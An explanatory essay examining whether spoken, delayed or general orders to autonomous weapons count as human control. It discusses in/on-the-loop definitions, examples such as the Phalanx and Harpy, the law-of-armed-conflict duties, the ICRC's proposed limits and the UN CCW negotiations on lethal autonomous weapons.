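# Whether spoken or delayed instructions meet human-in-the-loop requirements for weapons

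## How, when and in what detail a person can instruct a weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can select targets and use force against them without further human action. The US Navy has had one since 1980, a gun that defends ships against missiles. The war in Ukraine has made armies want many more, because a drone that depends on a radio link to its pilot fails when the enemy jams the link. Governments, armed forces and campaigners nearly all say that a human must stay in control of such weapons, but they disagree about what the human has to do and when. On one view, a person must approve each strike as it comes up. On another, a commander who gave a general order an hour earlier, perhaps by speaking to a computer, has already exercised control.

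Both camps tend to argue in terms of a "human in the loop". People use that phrase for several quite different arrangements.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual definitions come from a campaign document, Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which the group wrote with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic to argue for a ban. It sorts robotic weapons by how much a human takes part:

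- With a human **in the loop**, the weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command.
- With a human **on the loop**, the weapon can do both by itself, while an operator watches and can override it.
- With the human **out of the loop**, the weapon does both without any human input or interaction.

The Pentagon classifies these weapons by who selects the target. Its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, dates from 2012, and the 2023 revision contains the current definitions. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further operator input. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon that lets an operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

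Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches "in the loop" with semi-autonomous and "on the loop" with operator-supervised. The Pentagon's category of autonomous weapons includes supervised ones, as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out when it compared its own terms with the Pentagon's. *Warfare* (2026), however, gives "semi-autonomous" as another name for on-the-loop systems, which the Pentagon classes as autonomous. The meaning of "semi-autonomous" in a news story therefore depends on whose usage the story follows.

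*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), a paper about AI systems in general, offers a cleaner test for telling "in" from "on", which is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If the process stops, the person is a gate and is in the loop. If it carries on, the person is a switch and is on the loop. Two air defence systems that Human Rights Watch described in 2012 show the difference. The operator of Israel's Iron Dome was a gate, because the system detected a rocket and recommended a response, but the operator had to decide almost instantly whether to give the command to fire. With the American C-RAM, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, the robotics writer Peter Singer thought the operator had in practice only a veto, and half a second to use it, which makes the operator a switch. The two operators had about equally little time to think, so the test shows whether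 the person is necessary, but not whether the person's judgment is any good. Baum and Laux accept that a compulsory sign-off still counts as a gate on their definition, however routine it has become.

*Warfare* goes further and treats the difference between a human being on the loop and out of it as one of degree, since a human's ability to monitor and react is so far below the machine's. That seems right for the fastest systems, because a veto that operators can't use in time gives them very little control.

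The phrase "in the loop" has an engineering meaning and an everyday one. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, find what may be one of the earliest loops in an engineering diagram of a remotely supervised robot, where sensor readings go to a person and instructions go back to the motors. In everyday speech, keeping someone in the loop only means keeping them informed. A general who receives reports of a drone swarm's strikes is in the loop in this sense but does not control them. Wilson and colleagues are writing about AI decision systems in general, where they think the phrase mostly reassures people without telling them what the human does.

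The same ambiguity appears in American policy. In June 2026, after the White House had ordered an update of Directive 3000.09, a Defense Department official told a reporter for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, had already written in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that those words do not appear in it and that the omission was deliberate. The two statements are consistent only if the official means a loop that runs from a commander's authorisation of a mission to the mission's end, and Horowitz is denying a smaller loop around each shot.

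### Timing, form and detail

Before asking whether a person is in the loop, it helps to ask when the person gives the instruction, by what means, and how precisely it specifies the target.

A person can instruct a weapon continuously, at particular moments, or only once, before launch. A pilot who flies a drone until it hits something controls it continuously. South Korea's SGR-1 sentry robot required a decision at particular moments. Human Rights Watch described it during its trials on the border with North Korea, when it could detect a person two miles away by day and alert a command centre, where soldiers decided whether to fire its machine gun. Other weapons operate without further instruction after launch. Just Security gives the example of Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that could detect, attack and destroy enemy radars.

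Baum and Laux regard control in advance as different in kind from live control. Someone watching in real time can change a particular outcome, while someone who sets limits beforehand can only narrow the range of outcomes. Their example is a car's emergency brake, which acts too fast for the driver to interfere, although a person can adjust its sensitivity ahead of time. They add that the person must be able to see how the system behaved and then revise the limits; otherwise, the earlier choice was merely part of the design. A commander who releases a one-way munition can revise the limits for the next launch, but not for the munition already in the air.

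**Form** is the means of giving the instruction, such as a trigger, a button, a typed line, a finger on a map or a spoken sentence. It has become an issue because of orchestrators, software that turns a commander's spoken, typed or touch instructions into tasks for a group of drones. Neither set of definitions above rules a spoken order in or out. Human Rights Watch's in-the-loop weapon needs "a human command", and the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapon needs targets that an operator has selected, by whatever means. In practice, software has to interpret a sentence, whereas designers fix a button's meaning in advance.

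**Level of detail** is how much the person decides and how much is left to the weapon. The narrowest instruction names a single target, such as one particular truck. A slightly wider one names what the Department of Defense calls a specific target group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flight of aircraft. A still wider one names a class of target within an area, such as any tank of a given model inside a ten-kilometre square. To follow that instruction, the weapon needs a target profile, a general description such as a shape or radar signature that it matches against its sensor data. The department's directive does not count a general class, or a particular model of tank, as a specific target group, so a weapon that searches for any tank of that model counts as autonomous even though a human chose the model.

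The broadest instruction a person can give a weapon is a goal. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a future system that takes a goal from its user, then plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds and identifies the target, and chooses how to strike it. It assessed in mid-2026 that nobody had fielded a system that could do all of this, and that Russia's V2U drone came closest.

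The timing, form and detail of an instruction can vary independently. An operator watching a drone's video feed might say, "Hit the second truck, the one by the gate." That order is spoken, live and specific. An officer might also press a button at dawn to release twenty drones that will search a valley all morning for anything matching the profile of an armoured vehicle. That instruction is early and vague. Either instruction could also be typed. People who object to voice control itself, or are reassured by a physical button itself, are probably reacting to the timing or level of detail they associate with it.

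Delay can, however, make a specific order vague even when its wording stays the same. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The order satisfied the Pentagon's definition at launch because it named a discrete group. If the swarm now searches the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it comes much closer to hunting a class of target. The directive does not make clear whether the original selection still holds.

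### Three existing weapons

Three weapons already in service sit at quite different points on these scales.

| Weapon | When the person acts | Form | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun in automatic mode | Once, as an attack develops, with a chance to intervene afterwards | Switching on a mode | Any incoming threat that fits the system's criteria |
| Radar-guided air-to-air missile | Once, at launch | Releasing the missile | One aircraft that the pilot has judged hostile |
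| Remotely piloted drone | Continuously, up to the decision to fire | Pulling a trigger | One target that the crew has in view |

The Phalanx, a ship-defence gun from 1980, fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute and can search for, track and engage an incoming missile or aircraft by itself. According to Horowitz, a human normally controls it directly. When more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator switches on an automatic mode, and the gun engages them faster than a human could. American ships have used the system against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. Horowitz finds human judgment in the commander's authorisation and the operator's decision to change modes, but neither decision concerns a particular missile.

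Observers classify the Phalanx gun differently. It fits the Pentagon's operator-supervised category, and because it is purely defensive, the Pentagon's directive exempts it from the extra senior review that some autonomous weapons need. *Warfare* counts it as out of the loop for practical purposes. Human Rights Watch called it "automatic" rather than "autonomous", relying on the roboticist Noel Sharkey's distinction between a machine that runs a pre-set sequence in a structured setting, like a robot arm painting a car, and one that copes with an open setting. Unlike a town, a ship at sea with missiles coming at it is a fairly structured setting, which is a reason to be careful about treating the Phalanx's record as evidence for other autonomous weapons.

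The AMRAAM (AIM-120) missile, which entered service in 1991, is a harder case. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a discussion card for British defence project teams, describes a shot. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, establishes by various means that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a preset volume of sky, turns on its own radar, detects the aircraft and calculates an intercept. The pilot is in the loop if that means the decision to launch, but not if it means the guidance to the target. The card does not settle which definition is right, and there is probably no right answer.

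The Pentagon classes missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use tactics that make it as likely as possible that only the selected target is within the seeker's view when the seeker turns on. Carrying out the person's selection therefore depends on predicting where that target, and everything else in the sky, will be. Horowitz extends this example, arguing that if the seeker used computer vision to recognise aircraft, a person would still have authorised the force and launched the weapon, and the seeker would just be smarter. That holds as long as the pilot picked out an aircraft before firing. If the pilot fired into an area and left the seeker to find an aircraft, the instruction would have the same timing and form but less detail.

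With a remotely piloted drone such as the American Predator or Reaper, the aircraft supplies the surveillance and a person, often on another continent, decides whether to fire. Most people picture this when they hear "human in the loop". A single small drone strike in Ukraine takes three to six people, according to CSIS: a pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage. Remote control also requires an unbroken link between the operator and the aircraft, which jamming, hills, distance or the curve of the earth can cut.

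Engineers have responded by letting drones complete attacks without the operator, which moves them along the timing scale. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators still picked the final targets on their screens, but according to Just Security, each drone could adjust its course and continue after losing the signal. Operating procedures can also change a drone's place on the scale. The American firm Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each target, which puts the operator in the loop. An inspector therefore could not tell from an Altius's hardware whether its operator was in the loop or on it.

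### The legal duties

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies to attacks with any weapon. Three of its duties most directly affect how a person may instruct a weapon.

Under the principle of *distinction*, attackers must tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and aim only at the former. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

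*Proportionality* limits attacks on lawful targets. An attack is unlawful if the attackers expect it to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The test is what they could reasonably foresee when they decided, so a bad result does not by itself prove a breach.

*Precautions in attack* are practical steps to limit civilian harm. The people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose means and methods that minimize that harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

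There is disagreement about how much live human involvement these duties require. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) finds growing agreement in the UN talks on autonomous weapons that human judgment can take various forms, including judgment before the weapon is deployed. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes a more demanding idea of control, which it later proposes replacing. Under that idea, the person need not steer the weapon but must know enough about what it is doing, have room to decide, and be able to intervene. A pilot who launches a missile at one well-identified aircraft and cannot call it back has exercised judgment before the strike but cannot intervene in it. This leaves open which combinations of timing, form and detail count as human control.

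## The case for human approval of every strike

On the strictest view, a strike is under human control only if, shortly before the attack, a person sees the particular target and actively approves the use of force against it. An operator who merely lets an attack go ahead has not approved it, and neither has a commander who ordered strikes on a whole class of targets that morning. A spoken "yes" is as good as pressing a button, provided the speaker is looking at the target.

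### Who holds this view

Fewer people believe a human should approve every strike than the slogans suggest. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a campaign group that the philosopher Peter Asaro co-founded, came close in 2014, when it put three conditions to a UN meeting. The US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, compares them with three other organisations' definitions of human control. Under ICRAC's conditions, the commander or operator had to be fully aware of the target area, including any changes since the planning; take an active mental part in the attack, with enough time to think about the target, the need to attack it and the likely harm to others; and have a quick way to suspend or abort the attack. One attack can include several strikes, so even these conditions do not quite require a separate approval for each.

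Some military officers have said similar things. Brian Burridge, a British air chief marshal, thought the duty to assess proportionality required the last human in the chain to make a final judgment of the situation.

Other groups use equally strict language but ask for less. Kathleen Lawand, then head of the arms unit at the International Committee of the Red Cross, said in 2018 that decisions to kill "must remain with humans". But the conditions the Red Cross listed in 2017 were predictability, supervision with the ability to intervene, limits on how and where the weapon operates, and a well-informed operator. A weapon could meet all of them without anyone approving each target.

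Human Rights Watch and Harvard's clinic proposed in 2023 to ban weapons that by their nature lack meaningful human control, ban autonomous weapons that target people, and regulate the rest. Their proposal does not require approval of every strike. For attacks on people, it might have nearly the same effect, because the second ban would leave only weapons whose targets an operator has selected. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) describes Anthropic's limit as applying to weapons that attack with "no human involvement", and a general order given at dawn might well count as involvement.

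### Details nobody can list in advance

Whether a person is a lawful target often depends on what they are doing and intend to do, and the answer can change within minutes. The signs of a person's conduct and intent are too varied to list beforehand in an order or a target profile. If only a person looking at the scene can weigh those signs, a person has to look before each use of force.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) draws on his experience leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan to make this argument. He says soldiers infer intent from context and behaviour, while a computer compares pixels with patterns it has learned. He describes a child crouching by a road who could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a figure at an upstairs window who could be hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot.

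The doubtful premise is that only a person can weigh such signs. It is most plausible for a weapon that matches shapes to a fixed profile, because that weapon needs the list that nobody can write. A system that interprets a whole scene may not need such a list. DiNapoli finds it easy to imagine an AI that outperforms people on key parts of distinction and proportionality, since it could consider more factors and would never get tired. Ramos maintains that more data and computing power will not close the gap. But he explains how a computer processes an image without establishing how often it would be wrong about the figure at the window, or how often an exhausted soldier would be.

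Anyone who cares mainly about those error rates will value approval only as a means of reducing them. CNA (2018), an American defence research organisation, drew on recent US operations to recommend that the UN talks focus less on processes such as human control and more on preventing mistaken engagements. By that standard, an army should keep the approval step where it prevents mistakes but could drop it elsewhere.

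### Time to hesitate

The law of armed conflict limits attackers but does not require them to carry out every strike it allows. A person who must approve each strike can decline a lawful one. If such restraint sometimes saves lives, and is possible only while the decision is open, there is a reason to keep the decision open until the last moment.

DiNapoli illustrates this with a hypothetical autonomous Reaper drone. It follows a group of enemy fighters through a crowded city towards a known command post, waits until they turn into a quieter street, and fires, killing the fighters and a number of civilians. The strike may well be lawful, because the civilian deaths may not be excessive and the drone took a precaution by waiting. But one block further on, the fighters would have reached a clearing with no civilians. DiNapoli asks whether a human would have waited, but does not answer.

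Engineers could write a rule for this case, telling the drone to hold fire if the target's route leads somewhere emptier, but they cannot do the same for reasons to wait that they haven't thought of. The argument from hesitation therefore depends partly on the argument from unlisted details. Waiting can also lead to deaths if the fighters disappear and attack later. The half-second veto that Peter Singer attributed to the C-RAM operator is too short for an operator to reconsider, so this argument supports human approval only where the approver has a real chance to refuse.

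### Understanding what it means to kill

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object to them even if machines made fewer mistakes than people. For Asaro, the central moral question is whether a machine should make life-and-death decisions at all. In his view, the law requires combatants to consider the human lives their actions will take, and appeals to their compassion, rather than giving them a formula to calculate. The argument is that a killing can be justified only if whoever decides on it understands what it means to take a life, and that because a machine does not understand this, a human must decide.

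DiNapoli similarly thinks human involvement is necessary on one side of a war so that someone can recognise the humanity of the other. Renic and Schwarz argue in *Crimes of Dispassion* that autonomous violence dehumanises the people who inflict it as well as its targets. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) warns that leaders may use confidence scores and procedural checks as moral insulation, so that violence feels authorised but not their own. Having a person approve each strike does not remove this last danger, because the approver may also be looking at a confidence score.

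The argument supports approval of every strike only if we also assume that the person must understand each particular killing, not just that an order will lead to killing. An officer who releases twenty drones over a valley knows that people may die. Artillery crews have long killed people they never saw. A defender of the strict view could answer that it is worse for a machine to pick out a person to kill than for a shell to hit whoever is there, but many people will find that hard to accept.

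The Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* recalls that in 2024 a co-founder of Anduril mocked critics of autonomous weapons by asking where the moral high ground was in a landmine, which cannot tell its victims apart. Bell (2025), a US Army War College paper, cites landmines as a warning of what happens when human control diminishes. Both points can be right, because a weapon can be better than a landmine and still not be good enough. Bell also warns about "signature" drone strikes, in which American operators attacked people because their behaviour fitted a pattern, often without knowing who they were. Humans approved those strikes, so human approval does not guarantee the understanding that the argument for it requires.

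### The 2009 firefight

Ramos bases his case on a mistake he made. In August 2009 his platoon was 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan. The Rangers had taken casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet, and smoke from a burning ammunition cache was drifting up the ridge. Radio intercepts indicated the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers, watching through high-power scopes, reported enemy movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to engage.

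They fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

He accepts that AI might have helped that day by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. He concludes that a machine should inform the decision to kill but not make it. He limits this conclusion to close ground combat, and allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace.

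The episode shows human error at least as clearly as it shows the value of human judgment. Ramos gave live approval for a specific engagement, and the decision was still wrong. By his account, he relied on what others reported, so his approval added little new information. A machine with the same intercepts and reports of movement might also have fired, while one that also tracked the positions of friendly troops might not have. One incident cannot settle which outcome is more likely in general. The cases that would help most are those in which a platoon leader's doubts prevented a mistake, but they rarely leave a record.

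The case better supports the more modest claim that an approver needs information that could contradict the recommendation. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) raises a related doubt about whether the humans who make AI-informed targeting decisions in Gaza and Ukraine exercise meaningful judgment.

### The nuclear rule

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. An October 2024 White House framework, which DiNapoli quotes, prohibited government agencies from using AI to remove that human.

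A later administration can replace such policies, but a statute lasts until Congress changes it. The House of Representatives wanted the defence act for fiscal year 2025 to declare a "human in the loop" policy, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The act that became law in December 2024 refers to "positive human actions" instead. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation, summarises the provision as a policy that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards or the requirement for such actions when a president decides to use nuclear weapons. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that AI can still support early warning and strategic communications.

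Congress titled the section a "sense of Congress", which is weaker than a ban. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. For other weapons, the draft would require appropriate levels of human judgment, supervision and a means of intervening, but not approval of each strike. By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

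In November 2024, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That was a political statement, not a treaty. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) still called for agreements to turn this broad principle into operational safeguards.

None of these commitments amounts to the strict view. A president who orders a nuclear strike does not watch the target, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight. The nuclear rule requires a human to decide to begin the attack, but it allows a long gap between that decision and the explosion. Someone who thinks an order before launch is enough for a drone could therefore cite it as a precedent. However, a ballistic missile flies to a place that people have chosen, whereas an autonomous drone may select its target after launch.

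The reasons for the nuclear rule only partly apply to conventional weapons. A mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions of people, and a president may never have to decide whether to launch, so requiring a human decision is a very small burden. Hesitation can also be invaluable, as in September 1983, when the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false.

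A conventional strike is as irreversible as a nuclear one for the people it kills, but one error seldom endangers a whole country. An army at war may make thousands of strike decisions, some in seconds, and jamming can cut the link an operator needs to approve them. The nuclear reasoning applies best to conventional strikes that could start or widen a war, such as an attack on a nuclear power's early-warning radar. The argument about understanding what it means to kill applies fully to conventional strikes because it doesn't depend on the number of deaths.

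### Weapons that already fail the test

Armed forces have used weapons without per-strike approval for decades. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Phalanx gun, the Navy's Aegis combat system, the Army's Patriot air defence system and Harpy-class loitering munitions, all of which can attack under some conditions without a person firing each shot. Guided missiles also seem to be a problem for a rule requiring approval of every strike, because a missile like the AMRAAM finds its target after the pilot has released it. If governments accept all these weapons, it is hard to see why new ones should meet a stricter test.

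Under the strict view, a person must approve a strike but need not steer the weapon, so guided missiles are a weaker counterexample than they look. A pilot who has identified one aircraft and fires at it has approved that strike, just as a soldier approves a shot before the bullet arrives. The approval means less on longer flights, because more can change before impact. Taken literally, ICRAC's demand for a way to abort would rule out many missiles and every bullet, so defenders of per-strike approval would do better to treat it as desirable than as a requirement.

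The Phalanx in automatic mode and the Harpy do fail the requirement that a human approve every strike. Defenders of the requirement can exempt the Phalanx on principle, because their arguments concern judging people's intentions and taking their lives, which don't apply to an incoming missile. Human Rights Watch conceded in 2023 that the Pentagon's exception from senior review for defences of this kind may be legitimate. This reasoning does not fully cover the Phalanx, however, since it can also shoot at crewed aircraft. The Harpy is harder to excuse, because people work at the radar sites it attacks and nobody checks who is there just before it dives. A consistent defender of the strict view should probably call the Harpy unacceptable. Long use does not prove that a weapon is acceptable, since armies laid anti-personnel mines for generations before most states agreed to ban them.

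That leaves a narrower rule, under which a person must approve each strike that targets people or is likely to hit them. Under this rule, a drone that loses its link before anyone has approved the target would have to hold fire, which removes much of the reason for making it autonomous.

### DiNapoli's alternative

DiNapoli thinks the Pentagon should stop using the loop as a test and require meaningful human control instead, partly because people can define the loop however they like. A driver who sets adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process includes setting it, but on the loop if the process is only keeping a distance from the car ahead. The same problem arises when a fighter pilot gives tasks to uncrewed aircraft, as the US Air Force plans. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a human who only gives the initial order out of the loop, but others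 might say that person is on the loop.

A human-in-the-loop requirement does not exclude someone who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on. It also draws attention away from the system's designers. When the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors, the Navy first blamed the crew. Safety investigators later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely.

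DiNapoli's replacement test is whether a human can understand and shape what the system does. People can exercise this control while designing and testing the system, operating it, or supervising it, and less control at one stage requires more at another. He compares this to a father in a park, who can rely on a spoken instruction to his own well-taught child but may need to take a neighbour's child by the hand near a road. A person supervising a drone swarm does not have to control each attack, as long as she gets immediate feedback and can correct the swarm when it departs from her intent. He rejects a universal requirement that humans be able to intervene, partly because it conflicts with what states already do.

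The test excludes some systems. If an analyst asks an AI platform for a list of targets, and even its developers do not understand how it produces the list, DiNapoli finds no meaningful control, however careful the request. But he accepts that extensive testing can provide this understanding, and that programmers can exercise meaningful control over a C-RAM that fires by itself. By that reasoning, most well-tested weapons would pass the test.

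His Reaper example requires more. It is troubling because nobody could let the fighters walk another block. Good design might have made the drone wait, but if human involvement is meant to ensure that someone recognises the humanity of the people in the street, a programmer who finished work years earlier cannot do that.

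## The case for limits on time, place and targets

A middle position lies between requiring a person to approve every strike and leaving the weapon unrestricted after launch. It lets a person give the last order well before a strike, and in general terms, provided the weapon can operate only where and while that person's assessment stays true. For example, a commander who has checked that a stretch of sea contains only warships need not approve each shot if the weapon cannot leave that stretch and switches itself off before other ships could arrive.

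The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, sets out such a position in detail in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). The ICRC reasons that someone who activates an autonomous weapon chooses a target profile rather than a specific target, and so does not know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when or where. It concludes that the commander must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, allowing for foreseeable changes. A commander might be able to do that for a weapon that guards a patch of open sea for ten minutes, but nobody could do it for one that roams a city for a week. The limits are meant to narrow the range of possible strikes until a person can assess all of them at the start.

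The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain. The second group probably includes some swarms and some systems that keep learning after launch. The ICRC would allow all other autonomous weapons, with limits.

### What each limit protects

Consider again the officer who releases twenty drones at dawn to search a valley all morning for armoured vehicles.

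The first limit concerns the type of target. The ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, military radars and missiles. The law also permits attacks on objects that become military through their location, purpose or use, such as a hotel where troops are staying, but these can become civilian again while the weapon is searching. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then carries civilians again. A tank does not change in this way, and it is also easier to recognise, whereas a profile of the utility trucks that enemy soldiers drive would match the trucks of fleeing families. The officer's drones would meet this limit as long as their profile actually picks out armoured vehicles.

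The problem is worse with people, because a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. Even governments disagree about what some signals mean. The ICRC notes that France and Belgium treat a white flag as an offer to surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate. The ICRC therefore wants to ban, not just limit, weapons that are triggered by the people they target or whose target profile represents people. The ban would not protect a tank's crew from a weapon that targets tanks, so it does not satisfy those who think a human must understand each particular killing.

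Limits on duration and area keep the commander's assessment from going out of date. A larger area contains more that the commander has not checked, and a longer search leaves more time for things to change. If civilian vehicles turn up at a steady rate throughout the valley, the expected number the drones will meet is proportional to the area multiplied by the time, so halving both would cut it by three-quarters. An officer with a reconnaissance report from dawn might reasonably vouch for one road until half past six, but not for the whole valley until noon.

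A cap on the **number of strikes** limits the damage if the assessment was wrong. If tractors match the profile for armoured vehicles, twenty drones can hit tractors across the valley before anybody notices, whereas a single drone can hit only one. The cap also helps with proportionality. The ICRC points out that the military value of destroying identical vehicles changes with the battle. The twentieth vehicle might be worth much less than the first if the enemy has already begun to retreat.

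The ICRC would confine autonomous weapons to situations where there are no civilians or civilian objects. This is probably the most demanding limit, because it rules out most towns and any valley that people still farm. It also does the most to reduce the harm from mistakes, because a drone that misidentifies an object may kill a family in a village but would only waste a munition in an empty area.

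The ICRC's remaining limit requires a person to be able to **supervise the weapon, intervene and deactivate it**. It covers events the commander did not foresee, such as refugees entering an area that was empty at dawn. In Baum and Laux's terms, this supervisor is a switch rather than a gate, because the weapon may strike unless someone stops it. The requirement applies only "to the maximum extent feasible", and where supervision is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

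Together, the six limits would forbid the officer's plan but allow some weapons that don't get human approval for every strike. A Phalanx gun firing at missiles over open water would easily meet the limits. A Harpy might meet them if it searched briefly for radars on an empty stretch of coast. The ICRC discusses loitering weapons that attack radars and treats their lawfulness as a case-by-case question.

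### How armies use these weapons now

The ICRC argues that its limits follow existing practice. In October 2025 it reported that armed forces generally used autonomous weapons only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships. Most of the weapons operated only where civilians were absent or where barriers or other measures kept them out. Many were fixed in place. Human operators supervised almost all of the weapons in real time and could intervene.

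If that is right, a treaty containing the limits would restrict little of what armies do today. But the ICRC gives no figures to support "most" and "almost all", and the source it cites for supervised defensive systems dates from 2015. Its description fits ship defences and the systems that protect vehicles from incoming rockets better than it fits newer attack drones. The ICRC itself warns that armies are widening the range of targets and developing swarms and offensive loitering munitions.

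Mines are an exception to the pattern because armies have used them with far fewer restrictions. The ICRC counts them as rudimentary autonomous weapons, since a person or vehicle sets them off without any further decision by whoever laid them. States first tried restrictions, including fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stayed active. In 1997, most states decided these were not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them. That history supports the ICRC's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people, but it raises doubt about relying on limits for other autonomous weapons.

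### What governments have put in writing

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft in 2024 and kept revising it.

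In September 2025, Brazil's delegation spoke for 42 states that considered the draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the number had passed 70 a year later. Those governments endorsed a starting point rather than their own rule about human control, so their endorsement is no more specific about timing than the draft.

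The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains this central phrase: "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed". The purpose is to ensure that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law. Under the draft, states "should" achieve this through several measures:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
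- limits on the scale of the operation, including target types, duration, area and number of engagements;
- a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
- timely deactivation "and/or" a way for the weapon to destroy or disable itself;
- a defined perimeter and a restriction to "military objects".

This is close to the ICRC's list, but it contains no ban on targeting people and no requirement that civilians be absent. It also does not specify when a person must exercise the judgment, although the chair had already raised that question. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, he asked delegations in 2025 whether people could exercise control indirectly, "for instance before the system autonomously selects and engages a target", and what should determine the "amount and timing" of that control. Varella (2025), in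 *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, describes delegates still debating the meaning of the phrase that September.

The listed measures include a perimeter, a time limit and a cap on engagements. A person normally sets these before the weapon starts searching, so the draft implicitly counts at least some advance control as real control. It does not establish whether advance control is ever enough by itself.

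The November 2024 draft would have prohibited using weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgment, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A year later, the draft only called such control necessary. Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) that the text did not make clear that a lack of control justified a ban. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) worried that the talks had come to focus on legal compliance at the expense of meaningful human control more broadly.

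UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists three more versions that the chair circulated in 2026. The July version no longer restricted targets to military objectives by nature, and the ICRC asked states to restore that restriction and add a ban on targeting people. On 3 September the chair moved the paragraphs on the human role into an informal evening session, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The group adopted its report by consensus the next day.

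In den Bosch later told diplomats at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that the adopted report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, and specifies how people exercise them. Austria's delegate complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced major changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch nevertheless considered the result a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

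The report's definition covers a system that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that, because the definition depends on what a system can do, it might cover even sensors and software that could contribute to an autonomous strike.

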